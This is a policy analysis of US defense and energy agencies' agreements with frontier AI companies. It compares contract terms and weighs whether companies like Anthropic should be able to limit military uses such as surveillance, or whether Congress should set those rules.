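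*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what remains unknown about the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Participating companies presumably know at least their own obligations.

Early access could also help the government as a customer. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and that deadline would be easier to meet if testers had already spent 30 days with a model. But if officials can use the framework this way, a company negotiating its next military contract would already have shown them its model.

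### Rules for government buyers

Purchasing rules are less coercive, since a company can avoid them by not selling to the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes these rules across agencies. In April 2025, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to avoid becoming dependent on one AI vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, though these protections would be useful at the Pentagon too.

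Trump's June memorandum partly addresses that gap. It gave OMB and the committee that sets security policy for those systems 90 days to write rules for AI used in them, and told them to follow M-25-21, OMB's civilian policy on using AI, as closely as appropriate. It also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security work within 120 days, which is sensible because each supplier has been negotiating its own arrangements.

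GSA nearly imposed the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term on all civilian AI purchases, but it backed away in June, after companies had a chance to comment on its draft AI clause. Hegseth ordered the term into every Pentagon AI contract without such consultation. An AI company could therefore face a weaker demand from the Department of Agriculture than from the Army. That difference is reasonable if the Army's needs are more urgent, but it also means the public had a say only over the less dangerous uses.

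### What Congress could change

Most of the recent classified deals reportedly allow every lawful use, so Congress, unlike the Pentagon or the companies, could alter them all at once by changing what is lawful. If it banned the military from using AI to trace Americans through purchased location data, Google's and xAI's contracts would stop permitting that use the day the ban took effect.

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, and that the February threat would never have arisen if Congress had done so. He is probably right about the two limits Anthropic refused to drop, because Hegseth's main complaint was that unelected executives were making military policy, and that complaint would not apply to a law. But a statute would not have settled the argument over what Claude is trained to refuse.

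Congress would most likely pass new rules as part of the annual defense bill. The fiscal year 2027 bill was still unfinished in early December. Two months earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

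Congress also has to decide what to do about the Defense Production Act. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11, when the government's temporary funding also runs out. The Senate passed the funding measure 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

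Two proposals would extend the act by five years. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) would only change the expiry year from 2026 to 2031, leaving courts to decide whether the president can rewrite a software company's terms. A separate House bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would also make other changes to the act. Lawmakers could use that bill to specify whether "upon such conditions" includes a model's usage policy.

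## The agreements compared, term by term

US defense and energy agencies settled the same seven questions differently in almost every agreement they made with a frontier AI company between 2024 and 2026. In the table below, "not public" marks terms that neither side has released, and "reported" marks terms known only from press reports citing unnamed sources.

| Agreement | Who decides permitted uses? | Who holds the model? | Who may change it? | Who tests it? | Who sees how it is used? | Who owns the results? | How can either side leave? |
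|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototypes, 2025 | OpenAI said its own policies applied; others not public | Not public | Not public | Pentagon checks network security; other tests not public | Not public | Not public | Agreements can lapse in 2027; early exit not public |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic's usage policy, with two firm bans | Classified systems that Anthropic can't access | Anthropic trains a replacement; Pentagon decides whether to install it | Pentagon and cloud providers | Pentagon, not Anthropic | Not public | Pentagon can end or change the prime contract; Anthropic's exit not public |
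| OpenAI, classified | "All lawful purposes", with some limits | Cloud only, says OpenAI; location of weights not public | OpenAI updates the classifiers, it says; model changes not public | Pentagon must test autonomous systems; other tests not public | Cleared OpenAI staff have some role; extent not public | Not public | OpenAI says it can leave over a breach; clause not public |
| Google, classified | "Any lawful government purpose" (reported) | Not public | Google must adjust filters on request (reported) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
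| xAI, classified | "All lawful use" (reported) | Not public | Not public | National Security Agency reviewed Grok (reported); other tests not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | OpenAI promised to review uses; terms not public | Los Alamos, on a government-owned supercomputer | Not public | Not public | Los Alamos; OpenAI's access not public | Not public | Not public |
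| NNSA's tests of Claude | NNSA chooses the tests | NNSA's secure cloud | Anthropic | NNSA | NNSA | NNSA controls its findings; other terms not public | NNSA can halt the work; other terms not public |
| Genesis Mission memorandums | Later agreements | Later agreements | Later agreements | Later agreements | Later agreements | Energy Department must write a policy | Normally, either side can withdraw |

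The column on permitted uses is the fullest, largely because companies and officials argued about them in public. The column on ownership is nearly empty, though ownership could affect the Pentagon's costs for years. Suppose a military team spends a year writing instructions, test questions and connecting software for ChatGPT, then moves to Gemini. The team can reuse most of this work if the Pentagon has the rights to it, but may have to start again if OpenAI owns the parts its engineers helped write.

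The right to end the agreement is generally less useful to the company than to the government. Under an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, a contractor must typically keep working during a dispute and seek relief, usually money, afterward under the Contract Disputes Act. That remedy suits an unpaid bill, but if the Pentagon used a model for surveillance that the contract banned, paying the company two years later would not help the people whose records an analyst had searched. Prototype agreements fall outside the act, so the parties have only the dispute procedure they wrote for themselves.

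In wartime, a company may be unable to leave a contract. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. Anthropic instead offered to help the military move to another supplier, so the threat went untested.

### Holding a model and training the next one

An agency can control its copy of a model without controlling how the company trains the next one. The Pentagon controlled the copy of Claude Gov on its own systems, but Anthropic had decided what the model was good at and which requests it would refuse, and only Anthropic could supply a successor.

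Training does more than teach Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to the D.C. Circuit, Amodei says that Anthropic's training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A customer who installs Claude on its own machine gets these traits with the weights, whatever the contract allows.

A customer could try to change the model by training it further if it had the contractual right to do so, engineers who know how, and direct access to the weights, which a customer using the model through a cloud service may not have. Building a better model takes far more computing power and data than adjusting an existing one, as well as the AI company's research since the last version.

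If a company installed a new model on a classified network in January and refused to supply another, that copy would keep working just as well, but by summer rival companies might have released better models, and analysts might complain that they have superior tools at home. The Pentagon took more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, so a fixed copy would probably stay useful for about as long as it takes to replace the supplier. That protection is valuable in a war, but it doesn't give the Pentagon any say in how the next supplier trains its models.

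OpenAI could quickly fix faults in the safety software it says it runs for the Pentagon, but it could also use that software to block requests. A system isolated from the company would prevent such blocking, but the Pentagon would wait longer for improvements.

No agreement is known to give the government authority over training. Google's reported duty to adjust its filters comes closest, and the language on "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI says it rejected might have gone further.

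### What the government gets from a national laboratory

The Department of Energy has much more control over a weapons laboratory than the Pentagon has over an AI company. The department directs the work at Los Alamos, and it can replace the managing contractor while keeping the site, the supercomputers and most of the scientists.

When the Pentagon dismissed Anthropic, the company kept the people who would train the next Claude, along with the data, computers and methods. To control an AI developer as it controls Los Alamos, the government would need to own most of these things and keep the staff when it changed the management.

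It would also have to pay for them. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's operating expenses were $17.5 billion for the three months to September 30, or about $190 million a day. The Senate Appropriations Committee's proposed ceiling for a full year of the Genesis Mission, about $468 million, would have covered two and a half days of those expenses.

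That comparison overstates the cost of public ownership. Anthropic spends heavily to serve its commercial customers, and $2 billion of the quarter's expenses was an accounting charge for matching employees' donations. A government laboratory training models for a few agencies would need much less computing power. But even a tenth of Anthropic's spending would be $7 billion a year, about 15 times the Senate committee's figure.

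Owning a laboratory doesn't give officials complete control, either. The managing contractor's scientists usually know more about the research than the officials who supervise them, and they can take jobs elsewhere. A government-owned AI laboratory would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because frontier AI companies would compete for its staff. Ownership would still settle some questions that cause trouble in the contracts, such as who may retrain a model and who keeps it if the parties have a dispute.

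### How much a Pentagon contract is worth

Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. If the Pentagon had paid the full amount at an even rate, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter. That is about 1.8% of its $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15% of its $17 billion revenue in the same quarter a year later.

The Pentagon committed only about $2 million of the $200 million at signing. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic earned $2 million every 16 minutes and $200 million in about 26 hours.

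The award was small for OpenAI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* puts OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion, of which $25 million would have been just under 0.4%. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter, and the Pentagon prototype award could offset very little of it.

Companies have other reasons to want military work, including prestige, difficult problems to learn from and the chance of a larger contract later. Anthropic also sold Claude to the military through partners, so its prototype agreement was only part of its defense business. But threatening to withhold $25 million a quarter gives the Pentagon little power over a company of this size. This may help explain why Hegseth turned to measures that an ordinary customer can't take.

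Much more money is at stake when the government tells contractors to drop a supplier. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the most the prototype agreement could have paid in a year.

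The threat was also more serious when Hegseth made it than Anthropic's later revenue suggests. Nolan's figures imply that the company had about $4.8 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. A $2 billion loss would have been about 42% of that, but only about 12% of third-quarter revenue. Growth doesn't necessarily make a company safer, though, because if its sales to defense contractors grow along with the rest of its business, a ban covering those customers also costs it more.

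*Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that eight of the ten biggest US companies reportedly used Anthropic's products. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would have required any of them that also did business with the military to choose between the military and Anthropic.

Even the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld can be expensive for contractors. In a brief to that court, four groups filing as Industry Trade Associations (2026) argued that the exclusion applies to anything a contractor uses in performing a covered contract. A firm that sells logistics software to the Army may have built Claude into the product, or its programmers may have used Claude to write the code. The firm would have to find out, decide which of these uses the exclusion covers, and possibly rebuild the product. The groups wrote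 that their members had spent weeks studying social media posts and inconsistent official statements to figure out what to do.

They also warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The figures support this concern, because a contract worth a fraction of a percent of a company's revenue could expose it to a much larger loss. But so far there is little sign that frontier companies are leaving. OpenAI and Google both signed classified agreements after Hegseth threatened Anthropic, perhaps partly because refusing looked dangerous too.

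The Pentagon also needs these companies, as Tillipman pointed out in Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). The article also noted that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules beyond the military because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. The "any lawful use" clause nearly became such a rule, but GSA retreated from it, which shows that the Pentagon's influence has limits.

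### Should a supplier be able to say no?

Contracts like these have become one of the main ways the United States sets rules for military AI. Scholars and former officials disagree about whether companies should have any part in setting those rules.

Thayer argues that a company can't expect the benefits of "becoming embedded in military systems" while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". He writes that people accountable to the public, rather than profit-seeking corporations, should decide how the country fights. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) takes the same position and applies it especially to companies whose technology has major consequences for national security.

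Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, accepts part of this argument. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell it which missions to fly. But he thinks companies may choose their customers and their terms. If the two sides can't agree, Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon can find another supplier.

The F-35 comparison fits some limits better than others. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was partly a warning about its product's reliability, like an aircraft maker's maximum speed. Its ban on mass surveillance had more to do with values, since Claude might do that job too well. A general could reasonably defer to the maker on reliability but object to its having any say on values.

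Thayer has a point about dependence. But Anthropic's two bans were in place throughout the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon could have declined to rely on the model, or kept a second one ready, without requiring every company to accept every lawful use.

To test the principle, Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine that xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a different administration in 2029. He thinks a future president should be able to stop doing business with xAI. The example should trouble anyone who supports company limits mainly because they agree with Anthropic's, since the same principle would let companies with very different politics each decide which parts of the government's work to support.

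But the government's right to walk away from a contract doesn't allow it to punish the company. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, told the D.C. Circuit that the government may decline to do business with a company that can't meet its terms, but may not blacklist the company across the government for its opinions. Rozenshtein reports that Dean Ball, who was the lead drafter of Trump's AI action plan while in the White House, called the supply chain designation unnecessary when "cheaper options are on the table". A commentary from the University of Oxford names two such options, ending the contract or inviting new bids.

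Several former officials, including former defense secretary Leon Panetta, supported Anthropic in court. They may not want companies to set military policy. Rozenshtein, who also filed a brief for Anthropic, argued that Congress should make the rules.

### Private limits where the law has gaps

The usual argument for company limits is that they are better than nothing. The Oxford commentary and Rozenshtein agree with Anthropic that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal to take part may be one of the few obstacles to AI surveillance.

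Technical limits can help more than written ones. Tillipman notes that OpenAI's safety software might stop a prohibited use as it happens, but she thinks this protection is fragile. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the protection could depend on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors.

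Rozenshtein is more skeptical about limits set by companies. He argues that one company's refusal can't constrain the government, because the government will buy an unrestricted model from another. The agreements with xAI and Google largely support his argument, though OpenAI's March amendment on purchased data is a partial exception.

David Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with Anthropic's limits but opposes letting private companies set them. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) calls such limits "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a technology. Gantt argues that voters can't remove the people who write the limits, and that a new chief executive could quietly weaken them. He also expects shareholders to resist costly principles once Anthropic sells stock to the public.

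The revenue figures somewhat weaken Gantt's point about shareholders. Giving up a contract worth 0.15% of revenue on principle costs a company little, and investors might not notice. But a government campaign against the company would get their attention, so they may press the company to avoid a fight with the government even if they don't care about the contract.

Gantt argues that company limits make legislation less likely and that "the illusion of protection is more dangerous than its visible absence." If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, he writes, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about how the administration wanted to use AI. He points out that Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after the Church Committee, a Senate investigation, exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI.

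The history of Claude supports the first part of this argument, since Anthropic's two bans attracted little public attention before the dispute. The second part is less certain. The dispute made the gaps in the law obvious in February 2026, but Congress had passed no comprehensive rules on military AI by early December. People under surveillance in the meantime might well prefer an imperfect private limit. A company could partly answer Gantt's objection by publishing its limits and agreeing to let them expire when Congress legislates on the same subject.

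### What legislation would leave to contracts

Tillipman's objection to "regulation by contract" applies no matter who wins the negotiation, because a contract binds only the parties that signed it. The process can also be very informal. Many people learned about OpenAI's new limits on military surveillance from its chief executive's posts on X. The administration is also removing many purchasing requirements that are not required by statute, which may speed up buying but leaves more to negotiate in each contract.

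Rozenshtein suggests three kinds of legislation. Congress could decide which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions. It could require or forbid companies to build certain features into the systems they sell to the government. And it could make the Pentagon report more about how it uses AI. Congress already imposes conditions on weapons and intelligence work, so this would not be a new role for it.

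Pentagon lawyers would usually be the first to interpret legislation, often in secret, just as they would with an "any lawful use" clause. Congress can reduce this weakness by giving someone outside the Pentagon access to classified uses, as it did in 1978 when it created a special court to review applications for foreign intelligence surveillance. A company could ask for an outside inspector in its contract, but it can't give anyone the powers of a court.

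A law could also permit what a company wants to forbid. If Congress explicitly allowed the military to analyze purchased location data on Americans, Anthropic could still decline to help, but it could no longer argue that it was filling a gap in the law. Its refusal would rest on conscience or product safety, and the Pentagon could argue more strongly that elected representatives had settled the policy.

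Even with a surveillance law, the parties would need a detailed contract, because such a law wouldn't normally determine where a company's model weights are stored, how soon the Pentagon gets the next version, or who owns a model trained on military data. Congress could set minimum terms for these too, but terms that suit a chatbot that handles travel forms may not suit a model on a nuclear weapons laboratory's supercomputer.
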